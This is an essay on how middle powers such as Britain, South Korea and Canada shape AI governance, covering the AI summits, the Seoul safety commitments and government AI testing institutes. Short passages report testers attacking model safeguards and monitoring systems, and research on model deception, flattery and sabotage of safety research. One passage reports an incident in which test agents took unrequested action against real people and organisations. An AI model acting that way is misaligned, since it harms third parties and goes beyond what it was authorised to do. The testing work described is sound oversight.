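# Middle Power Diplomacy and the Role of Mid-Sized States in AI Governance

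## What middle power diplomacy means

In middle power diplomacy, states that cannot impose their will on others try to shape international rules, mostly by building coalitions and working on a small number of issues. Australia, Canada and Norway are the usual examples. It is not obvious how this could work. Without a huge market to close or a large army to use, a middle power has little to threaten with, so the states whose conduct it hopes to change can usually ignore it.

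In 1969, the political scientist Robert Keohane described a middle power as a state whose leaders think that it "cannot act alone effectively" but may be able to affect the whole system through a small group or an international institution. Cooper and Mo (2013) still found this description valid in *Middle Power Leadership and the Evolution of the G20*. Such a state's influence, if it has any, comes from its ability to get others to act together.

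Artificial intelligence raises the puzzle again, because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models currently available, come almost entirely from the United States and China, while their risks affect every country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says that other governments have to govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

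### Where the term comes from

The idea of a middle power is older than the practice of middle power diplomacy. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) finds it in the work of the sixteenth-century Italian writer Giovanni Botero, who placed a middle class of states between the great and the small. The South African statesman Jan Smuts used the idea in 1918 when writing about the future League of Nations, but it caught on only after 1945, when Canada began describing itself as a middle power. At the founding of the United Nations, Australia's external affairs minister, Herbert Evatt, tried to strengthen the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, at the expense of the Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes.

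Middle powers had less room for this kind of diplomacy during the Cold War, and Canada settled into quieter work as a mediator. The high point came in the late 1980s and 1990s, when Australia promoted a peace plan for Cambodia and a ban on mining in the Antarctic, Norway started the Oslo peace process in the Middle East, and Canada campaigned against apartheid. *Middle Power Diplomacy* (Evans, 2011) gives the fullest account of the period by a participant. Gareth Evans was Australia's foreign minister for much of that time, so his account is well informed but rather favourable. After 1996 a conservative Australian government dropped the label "middle power". Its foreign minister, Alexander Downer, thought the term demeaning and preferred "pivotal".

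### Rank, place in the world economy, or conduct

Scholars have never agreed on which states are middle powers. The simplest method is to rank states, as Carsten Holbraad did in 1984 by gross national product, a measure of national income. He concluded that states in the middle of the ranking could at most lead their own regions, and then only on matters that the great powers did not much care about. *Middle Powers in the Agency-Structure Debate* (de Pantz, 2018) argues that Holbraad assumed rather than found that middle powers fail to change the international system, because he defined them by their lack of material strength and looked for influence only in material strength.

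Rankings also produce odd results. Evans notes that in 2011 Australia ranked 50th in the world by population but 13th by economic output, while Norway ranked 117th by population and 25th by output. Solomon (1997) reproduces a list based on gross national product that puts China, India and Iran in the same class as Denmark.

A different school looks at a state's place in the world economy. On this basis, *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations* (Jordaan, 2003) separates traditional middle powers from emerging ones. Traditional middle powers, such as Canada, Norway and Australia, are rich, stable and fairly equal democracies with little influence in their regions. Emerging middle powers, such as Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia and Turkey, are newer and much more unequal democracies that are poorer than the core of the world economy but often dominate their regions. They press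 for reform of global economic rules, while traditional middle powers offer concessions to defuse such demands. Jordaan thinks that neither group wants to overturn the rules, since both do better under them than poorer states do.

*Relocating Middle Powers* (Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, 1993) proposed the definition that most later writers use or attack. It identifies middle powers by what they do, so a mid-ranked state that is not active in diplomacy does not qualify. The passage that Evans quotes lists a "tendency to pursue multilateral solutions to international problems", meaning solutions that many states negotiate together, a tendency to take compromise positions in disputes, and a tendency to let ideas of "good international citizenship" guide diplomacy.

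The 1993 book also describes how such states exert influence. Efstathopoulos (2018), in *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model*, picks out forming coalitions with like-minded states, concentrating on chosen issues, and leading through ideas and salesmanship where they lack money and arms. Solomon describes a further role as manager, in which a middle power builds institutions, whether formal organisations, conventions or shared norms.

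Cooper and his co-authors sort this activism along two scales. One runs from "heroic" (ambitious and risky initiatives) to "routine" (cautious ones), and the other from "discrete" (a handful of big projects) to "diffuse" (many small ones). They place Australia towards the heroic and discrete ends, and Canada and Norway towards the routine and diffuse. Evans admits he was pleased to read this but does not think the labels fit. In his view, countries did heroic things when the times allowed it and their governments were keen, and otherwise did quieter things or nothing.

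### Niche diplomacy and the conditions for success

Concentrating on a few issues is called niche diplomacy. Andrew Cooper, quoted by de Pantz, describes it as "concentrating resources in specific areas best able to generate returns worth having". A mid-sized foreign ministry can follow only a limited number of negotiations properly, so it does better to know one subject thoroughly than to send someone to every meeting. Countries usually choose a subject on which they already have expertise or a record. Evans regards niche diplomacy as good tactics, but also as a necessity for states with too few diplomats.

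Choosing a niche does not guarantee that an initiative will succeed. Evans lists four things an initiative needs, and it can fail for lack of any one of them.

Evans's first condition is opportunity. Australia suggested sanctions against Myanmar in the early 1990s, but the idea failed because too few governments were ready to support it. The second is capacity, by which he means embassies and officials but also stamina. Many sensible proposals fail because the people behind them get tired, and he attributes much of the success of the Cambodian peace plan to persistence. The third is creativity. A government that cannot compel others has to offer a way out of the deadlock that the stronger parties have not thought of or could not propose themselves.

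Credibility, the last of the four, depends partly on avoiding hypocrisy. Australia could argue for free trade because it was opening its own economy. Credibility also requires others to believe that the state is acting independently and not on behalf of a bigger ally. Evans does not think this rules out alliances, since Australia had one with the United States throughout. Weakness can even help a state's credibility. Australia could propose the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC without alarming anyone, whereas if the United States or Japan had proposed it, each might have suspected the other's motives, and smaller countries might have suspected both.

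### Two cases: farm trade and landmines

Scholars of middle powers discuss the Cairns Group more often than any other case. In the mid-1980s, the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, were competing to subsidize their farm exports. This hurt countries that depended on exporting wheat, beef or sugar and could not afford to match the subsidies. New world trade talks, the Uruguay Round, were about to open.

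In August 1986, just before the Uruguay Round of trade talks began, ministers from fourteen farm-exporting countries met in the Australian town of Cairns. They came from Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Fiji, Hungary, Indonesia, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Thailand and Uruguay. This was an unusual mix by Cold War standards, and *Middle power leadership and coalition building* (Higgott and Cooper, 1990) calls the group atypical because it crossed regions and existed for a single issue.

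Much of the group's work from then on was writing, which is what leadership through ideas involves in practice. The United States submitted a proposal in July 1987, and the group submitted its own by the end of the year. In July 1988 the group offered a "framework approach" that excused developing countries from the first steps of reform, which made it easier for its poorer members to keep supporting the effort. A meeting in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in November 1989 led to a comprehensive plan. Meanwhile, Australian officials produced technical studies on how to measure protection, so that negotiators could compare one country's subsidies with another's tariffs.

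The coalition was also fragile. Canada submitted a separate proposal in October 1987, and by July 1988 an Australian newspaper was reporting that Canada might leave the group.

The Cairns Group won part of what it wanted. The Uruguay Round ended in 1994 with an Agreement on Agriculture that set binding limits on farm subsidies, though the cuts were far smaller than the exporters had sought. The United States and the European Community struck the decisive bargain between themselves at Blair House in Washington in November 1992, and the rest of the world largely had to build on it. Higgott and Cooper, writing two years before that deal, concede that they risk overstating the group's importance in order to correct its neglect by others. The group probably helped to keep farming on the agenda and to give the two powers proposals to argue over, but it is hard to say whether they would have settled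 on much the same terms without it.

Canada launched the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which states signed in Ottawa in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Jordaan stresses that the middle powers behind it worked closely with international campaign groups. They could proceed without the largest military powers because each government that joined gave up its own mines, which was useful even if those powers kept theirs. Farm exporters had no such option, since only Washington and Brussels could cut the subsidies that hurt them. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like farm trade than landmines. A treaty among countries that do not build frontier models would not limit the companies that do, unless those countries had some leverage over them.

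### What critics say

Many critics complain that the 1993 definition is circular because it defines middle powers as the states that practise middle power diplomacy, and middle power diplomacy as what middle powers practise. Jordaan credits a version of this point to the political scientist David Black, and Evans makes it too. Evans also asks whether Australia stopped being a middle power when it stopped behaving like one after 1996.

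Efstathopoulos defends the definition by making conduct only one part of it. One can begin with states of middling capability and then ask which of them consistently build coalitions and seek multilateral solutions. He would also require that a state get some of what it wants before it counts as a middle power. This removes the circularity, but nobody could then ask whether middle powers are effective, because ineffective states would be excluded by definition. Evans has a simpler solution. He gives up the list of states and keeps the description of the diplomacy, which any state may take up or drop. That description is enough for judging what particular governments have achieved.

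Robert Cox, a Canadian theorist of world order, and his followers make the more political complaint that middle powers are not neutral helpers. In their view, middle powers work through institutions that reflect the interests of the strongest states, which makes those institutions look fair. Jordaan calls middle powers "stabilisers and legitimisers" of an order from which they profit. As evidence, Solomon notes that Canada spoke up for poor countries' development while imposing quotas on their clothes and shoes, and that both Canada and Australia defended Kuwait's sovereignty in 1990 after keeping silent about Indonesia's seizure of East Timor in 1975.

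Self-interest is not much of an objection to Evans's view, since he never claimed that good international citizenship was charity. A state that helps with its neighbour's drug problem may get help with its own pollution, and a reputation for principle is useful in other dealings. The charge that middle powers prop up the existing order is harder to answer, but it is not true in every case. Cooper and Mo point to coalitions that opposed the United States over landmines and the International Criminal Court. Jordaan himself accepts that single-issue campaigns have succeeded against the wishes of the dominant power, though he doubts that they add up to a different order.

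Two of the three scholars who wrote the 1993 definition have since criticised the idea of middle powers as good international citizens. Cooper wrote with Mo in 2013 that this image was prone to "nostalgic mythology". Richard Higgott (2026) writes that middle powers were never as internationalist or as well behaved as the model suggested, and that plenty of other states seek compromise too.

Higgott also thinks that middle powers have changed. The earlier ones were mostly Western and mostly loyal to Washington, while today's include India, Indonesia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. They are less inclined to bandwagon, or line up behind a stronger state for a share of its protection or gains. More often they hedge, keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on any one of them. India cooperates with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean while buying Russian oil and negotiating with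 China over their border. Australia is building up its military ties with Washington but refuses to cut its economic ties with Beijing. Higgott reads even the January 2026 Davos speech by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, which revived the term, as an argument for self-preservation and less dependence on America.

Coalitions are still useful. Patrick, writing in the same year, expects middle powers to have more influence when others trust them to solve shared problems. But the coalitions will be looser and shorter-lived, and their members will often also have a separate deal with one of the great powers.

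### Middle powers in AI

The term has a narrower meaning in writing on AI policy. The policy writer Anton Leicht used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues drop the requirement of wealth, partly because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they study. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer but can still affect how companies deploy models and what the models' developers must demonstrate, through its market, regional influence or rules. The definition includes the European Union as well as individual states.

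This definition leaves out conduct, so a country can be an AI middle power without doing any diplomacy. Its status depends on whether a developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold taken from a Californian law. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, which both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither had crossed the threshold. One large training run could change either country's status.

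The use of the term in AI governance also fits badly with older uses. Schwab and colleagues include Britain, France and India, but Evans ranks all three as major powers, Britain and France because of their permanent seats on the Security Council. Jordaan excludes India because it is a nuclear power outside the West. Most Middle Eastern states also fail his criteria, yet the AI sample includes the United Arab Emirates. The Belfer Center's *Middle Powers Intellectual Framework* focuses on countries that have placed themselves between the United States and China without a full formal commitment to either, a description that fits awkwardly with American treaty allies such as Canada and Japan.

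Britain is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind, a leading developer of frontier models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the classification depends on whether one goes by the laboratory's location or its owner's. Schwab and colleagues designed their test to identify states that cannot regulate a model at the point where its capabilities are set, but Parliament could in principle pass a law for a laboratory in London. Britain can still reasonably be called a middle power, because the owner could respond to such a law by moving the work to California.

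## Hosting the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Britain's laws could do little to constrain frontier AI developers, but Britain could invite them to meet with the governments that do have power over them. It hosted the first AI summit in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted the later ones. Canada and France had already launched the Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments and experts, in 2020. In 2023 Japan used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

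### What a host controls

A country that hosts a summit normally chairs it too, and a chair has powers that the other participants lack. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains that governments accept this because talks among many countries can fail without a chair's help. The agenda may be too crowded to negotiate over, or governments may conceal what they would settle for and so miss a deal that would have suited all of them.

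The chair keeps the agenda manageable by deciding what the meeting will discuss, in what order, and who speaks. It meets the delegations one at a time to look for a deal they would all accept, because they tell it things they would not tell each other. It can then write a single draft to replace the competing ones, and from that point the others mostly argue about the chair's wording. Tallberg expects chairs to use this advantage to push the deal they like best when everyone would accept any of several.

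The host of an AI summit also decides whom to invite, since the series has no fixed membership. Much of the drafting happens before the summit opens. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired the working group for Paris, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups met for seven months. The Council of the EU (2025) sent the Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, to European governments three days before that summit opened.

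A chair has much less freedom when every participant must agree, because it has to satisfy the most reluctant one. Tallberg adds that when the chair rotates, governments tolerate some self-interest from whoever holds it, since their own turn will come. The drawback of rotation is that a new chair may drop what the last one started.

AI summits have no voting rule, and their declarations are not binding. A government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without stopping the others. In practice, the host has to choose between a stronger text with fewer signatories and a weaker one with more.

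### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government called the meeting for the narrow purpose of settling the next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI" (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). Until then, policymakers had mostly talked about "AI ethics", according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

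Twenty-eight countries and the European Union attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, along with company executives and researchers. Sunak invited China over objections from members of his own party, and the invitation led to the United States and China both signing the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government (2023) named both countries in the first sentence of its announcement.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and placed a particularly strong responsibility on the companies that build such models. They promised much less than this language might suggest. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write national policies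 that could differ between countries, and meet again in 2024. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

The side results were more concrete. Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test AI models. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on the state of the science, and an interim version came out in time for the next summit. A minister told the UK Parliament that British officials had also used the run-up to press the leading companies to publish their safety policies.

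Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not given it pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and billed it as a "mini summit". Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. CSIS reports that the hosts reused the Bletchley guest list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Attendance fell; *AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) counts 20 governments.

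Yoon broadened the agenda by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to safety. Critics complained that this diluted the focus on safety, the one thing that had made Bletchley different from other meetings on AI. CSIS thought the criticism had some merit, but still considered the summit a success.

Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the leaders' text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The ministers' statement was more ambitious, and more specific than the text agreed at Bletchley. 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier models (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). A threshold is a level of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, for instance by helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. China,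 whose signature was one of the two that mattered most, had signed at Bletchley but signed neither document in Seoul.

The most important result was the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024), which sixteen companies signed, a number that later rose to twenty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, setting thresholds for severe risk and explaining what it would do if a model approached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories included Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and firms from the United Arab Emirates, France and South Korea.

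### Whether the companies kept their promises

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, six of the twenty signatories had still not published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, names them as 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. That leaves twelve with a framework of the promised kind.

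The six companies that did not comply include three from China, one from the United Arab Emirates and one from France, which hosted the summit that was the deadline. The biggest American developers all complied.

It is harder to say how much of this the summit caused. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before Seoul. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the deadline probably made them act, or at least act sooner.

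The companies that publish these frameworks set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the policies in February 2025 and concluded that the companies had fallen short of what they promised, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

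### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and made India its co-chair. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. President Emmanuel Macron also wanted investment, and announced about €109 billion, mostly private money, as the summit began. Participants came from more than 100 countries.

The statement from the 2025 Paris summit covers access to AI, jobs, energy use, market concentration and open models. Its signatories launched a platform for "public interest" AI and an observatory of AI's energy use. The statement contains very little about the dangers of frontier models. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not take up the risk thresholds that ministers had promised to develop nine months earlier.

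The version of the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused to sign, ThePrint reported. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. Its spokesman said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

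### New Delhi, February 2026

India wanted its summit to focus on development and attract investment. It organised the programme around seven themes, which it called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the event had brought in more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*.

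The New Delhi declaration had far more support than any before it. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as supporters. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

The signatories could all sign because the document commits them to little. They mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that India and others had set up, such as a charter on spreading AI resources and a collection of successful uses. The document is short, but it uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The nearest equivalent is a passage on secure and trusted AI, which recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" among other things.

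| Text | Countries | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28, later 29 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

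### Britain and South Korea as hosts

Britain and South Korea co-hosted an AI summit but wanted different things from it. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a paper comparing the two countries, presented at a conference in June, attributes their different approaches to domestic preferences and to how they hedge between the major powers.

The summits' record fits this fairly well. As sole chair, Britain kept to frontier safety, a niche where it had expertise. South Korea added innovation and inclusion as soon as it shared control of the agenda. While its science ministry co-hosted the ministers' meeting, its foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum in the same building.

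Britain and South Korea differed more clearly in Paris. South Korea, Canada, Japan and Australia, all American allies, signed a text that China supported and the United States rejected. Britain joined the United States in not signing. This looks like bandwagoning by a new government that had promised AI regulation and then put more effort into attracting American investment. However, the reason Britain gave is consistent with what it had wanted since Bletchley, and a government that cared mainly about security had grounds for finding the Paris text thin, regardless of the American position. Britain's decision to sign an even thinner text in New Delhi a year later, when the United States signed too, makes the bandwagoning explanation more convincing.

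The study also finds that middle powers have become increasingly important in shaping AI governance. The summits support this finding if shaping governance means influencing agendas and texts, but they are weaker evidence that middle powers influence what the great powers do.

### Prestige, investment and American consent

One explanation of the summits, less flattering than middle power diplomacy, is that governments host them for prestige. Each host has given the event its own theme, from safety to action to impact, as one would expect of leaders who want a summit to be remembered as theirs. But Tallberg's account of rotating chairs would predict the same pattern even if all the hosts were sincere.

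A better test of whether a host wants prestige is whether it chooses signatures over content. A government seeking prestige needs many countries to sign, even if the text is empty. New Delhi fits that pattern. In the Seoul ministers' statement, the hosts asked for something specific and went ahead without China.

The desire for investment explains much about the Paris and New Delhi summits, where leaders announced enormous sums. These figures are hard to take at face value, since companies have good reason to use a summit to announce data centres they already planned to build, but the hosts clearly wanted the announcements. The business association digitalswitzerland expects the next summit to help make Switzerland a "trustworthy hub for AI investments". This motive does not explain Bletchley very well, because a government that only wanted investment would not have opened with catastrophic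 risk.

American consent explains more than either. President Joe Biden's administration was already worried about frontier models in 2023 and had issued an executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit, so Britain was asking for something the Americans were willing to give. Of Evans's four conditions for a successful initiative, only opportunity disappeared when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. France then produced a declaration without American support. India regained that support with a declaration that required nothing of the United States, though India may well have written the same text anyway, because development was its own priority.

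The need for consent limits what hosts can achieve, but they still shaped the summits. The United States did not propose the series, and Britain chose frontier safety as the subject and brought China into the talks. The hosts also set the February 2025 deadline for company frameworks, which several American firms met after their own government had lost interest. This is the best evidence that hosting changed what anyone did, though it concerns what companies published more than how they built their models.

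Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states have the decisive say in setting agendas and in negotiating and implementing commitments, even when companies take part. The summits' agendas and declarations fit this claim. The implementation of the Seoul commitments does not, because only the companies could carry them out and no government had agreed to punish those that failed to.

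### Waiting for a crisis

Some researchers doubt that any summit could do much better. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, argues that binding international coordination is close to impossible at present. The United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would open its models and training methods to outsiders. Middle powers worry about growth and access to the technology, so they have little interest in strict rules. Better drafting would not remove these obstacles, since they come from what the governments want.

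On this view, rapid progress will come only after a disaster forces governments to act. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter capital rules for banks and a new Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system.

Defenders of the summits can reply that they create habits and texts that later rules can build on. Wilkinson and colleagues largely agree, and they recommend drafting treaties and "red lines" in advance. In the cases they studied, governments did best after a crisis when they could use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The Financial Stability Board, for example, grew out of a discussion forum that the G7 founded in 1999 and that few people would have called powerful before 2008.

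The strength of the reply depends on what the summits leave behind. In Seoul, 27 governments said they would develop shared thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which would be very useful just after an accident, but the Paris and New Delhi texts did not take this further. Something similar may be happening to Japan's initiative, the Hiroshima Process. Ministers updated its reporting scheme in May 2026, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in June. The scientific report, the testing institutes and the company frameworks are a better foundation for later rules than the declarations are.

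### Geneva and the UN dialogue

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge. It named two priorities: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The second puts safety back on the agenda. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, which is low compared with most foreign policy spending.

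The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue may rival the summits or complement them. The UN General Assembly created it, and signatories at the Paris summit had reaffirmed their commitment to starting it. It differs from the summits mainly in having no guest list. All 193 member states have a seat, and people from more than 170 countries came, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The chairs came from two small states, El Salvador and Estonia.

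Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the summits' change in focus since Bletchley had less to do with the preferences of particular hosts. Most governments have no frontier developer to worry about and want access to the technology, so a host that invites more of them is likely to hold a summit more like New Delhi's.

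The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. China took the dialogue more seriously but was also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Later that month, 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the dialogue cannot bind either power. Its more modest hope is that the UN will link existing initiatives, including those of smaller coalitions, so that other countries can at least agree on terms, risk categories and ways of reporting incidents. The summits could feed into that work, and Switzerland has said it wants to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses in 2027. But the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York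 in May 2027, so the dialogue may have ended before the Geneva summit opens a month later.

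## Government AI institutes and their network, 2023 to 2026

Government testing institutes are probably the most lasting result of the Bletchley summit. These bodies, usually called AI safety institutes, test advanced AI models and study their risks.

A government AI institute is the clearest case of niche diplomacy in AI for a country without a frontier developer. Training a frontier model costs more than most governments would spend, but testing one mainly requires a good team of specialists. If the team is good enough, developers will want to know its findings and other governments its methods.

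### How testing works

No British law requires developers to submit their models for testing, so the government asks them to agree to provide access, ideally before release. The institute's staff then try to get the model to do harmful things. They give it hacking exercises, look for ways around its safeguards, and measure how much it would help someone build a biological weapon, for example, compared with working without it. They report the results to the developer, which may still have time to fix any problems, and sometimes share them with allied governments or publish them.

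Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year they had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, the British AI Security Institute's running list of its publications.

The company gets free advice from this arrangement, some of it from people who know more about weapons and intelligence than its own staff, and the government gets an early look at upcoming models. But the government depends on the company's goodwill, since the company can refuse access or hand over a model too late for thorough testing. Schwab and colleagues note that independent testers complain of getting days rather than weeks. The arrangement also depends on Washington's tolerance, since most of the companies are American and it could tell them to stop cooperating.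 In June 2026 Washington showed it was willing to cut off foreign access to a frontier model.

A developer's consent matters less for open models, which anyone can download. The British institute has tested Chinese systems this way. In July 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use such tests to see how fast China is catching up, but if the tests only take place after release, it is too late to fix anything they find.

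### Britain's institute

Britain set up its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls it the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced models, and the only one with ample resources. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now lists over 100 technical staff. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

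DSIT, the British science and technology department, planned to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a lot for a testing body, but good tests are becoming more expensive and the budget does not grow. Models do better at long tasks when they can use more computing power, so a cheap test may underestimate what a model can do.

The institute's access has improved considerably since the companies' slow start after Bletchley. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend. By July 2026 it was also testing frontier companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them. The companies'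 willingness to allow this suggests they think they can learn from the institute's staff.

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without being asked to. It had given the agents internet access to make the exercise realistic. Schwab and colleagues counted nineteen such events across ten test runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident was embarrassing because the institute's influence rests on its expertise, though two frontier developers disclosed similar incidents and the institute published its own account.

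### Institutes in other countries

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India set up government AI institutes after Britain did. Their institutes are smaller than Britain's, and most do narrower work in the same field.

Singapore has come closest to Britain in making agreements with leading developers. It also publishes testing methods for others to use, and its institute has written about how to test a whole AI system, such as a customer service agent, instead of the underlying model. Testing whole systems makes sense for a country that will use far more AI than it builds.

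In 2024, Canada agreed to work with Britain's institute, and its 2026 national strategy promises to expand its own. One Canadian body runs academic research programmes, and another does research the government requests. Canada also has a voluntary code for AI companies, but an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said it carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

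Japan's testing requirements are strongest in government procurement. A 2026 guideline requires suppliers that want to sell generative AI to the state to pass checks before release and again after a major update. France's institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators who are short of time, computing power and access, as most are, start from the decision a test is supposed to inform.

When Britain and the United States began avoiding the word "safety", the director of South Korea's institute bluntly defended the original purpose. "We are doing science", he said, and safety risks "don't suddenly disappear".

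### The Network

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, so the network can test Chinese developers' models only if the developers have made them public.

Members ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the second, they gave two open models the same prompts in ten languages and found that the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. In some languages, automatic graders were also less reliable than human graders. The third exercise covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its main purpose was to check whether the testing methods worked. This has to come before judging the models, because two governments cannot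 compare results if they have asked different questions and scored the answers differently.

The United States skipped the second and third exercises. By then its new administration had lost interest in AI safety, or at least in using the term. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The two governments also proposed renaming the Network, but Rachovitsa reports that the other members refused.

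Since its change of name, the British institute has published work on how AI persuades people, on models that flatter their users, and on whether models would sabotage safety research. These are safety topics by any ordinary definition, so Rachovitsa goes too far, at least for Britain, in describing a sharp turn in British policy after which the British and American bodies dealt only with security. The new name probably made it easier to keep working with Washington, which would mean that Britain was bandwagoning more in its vocabulary than in its research.

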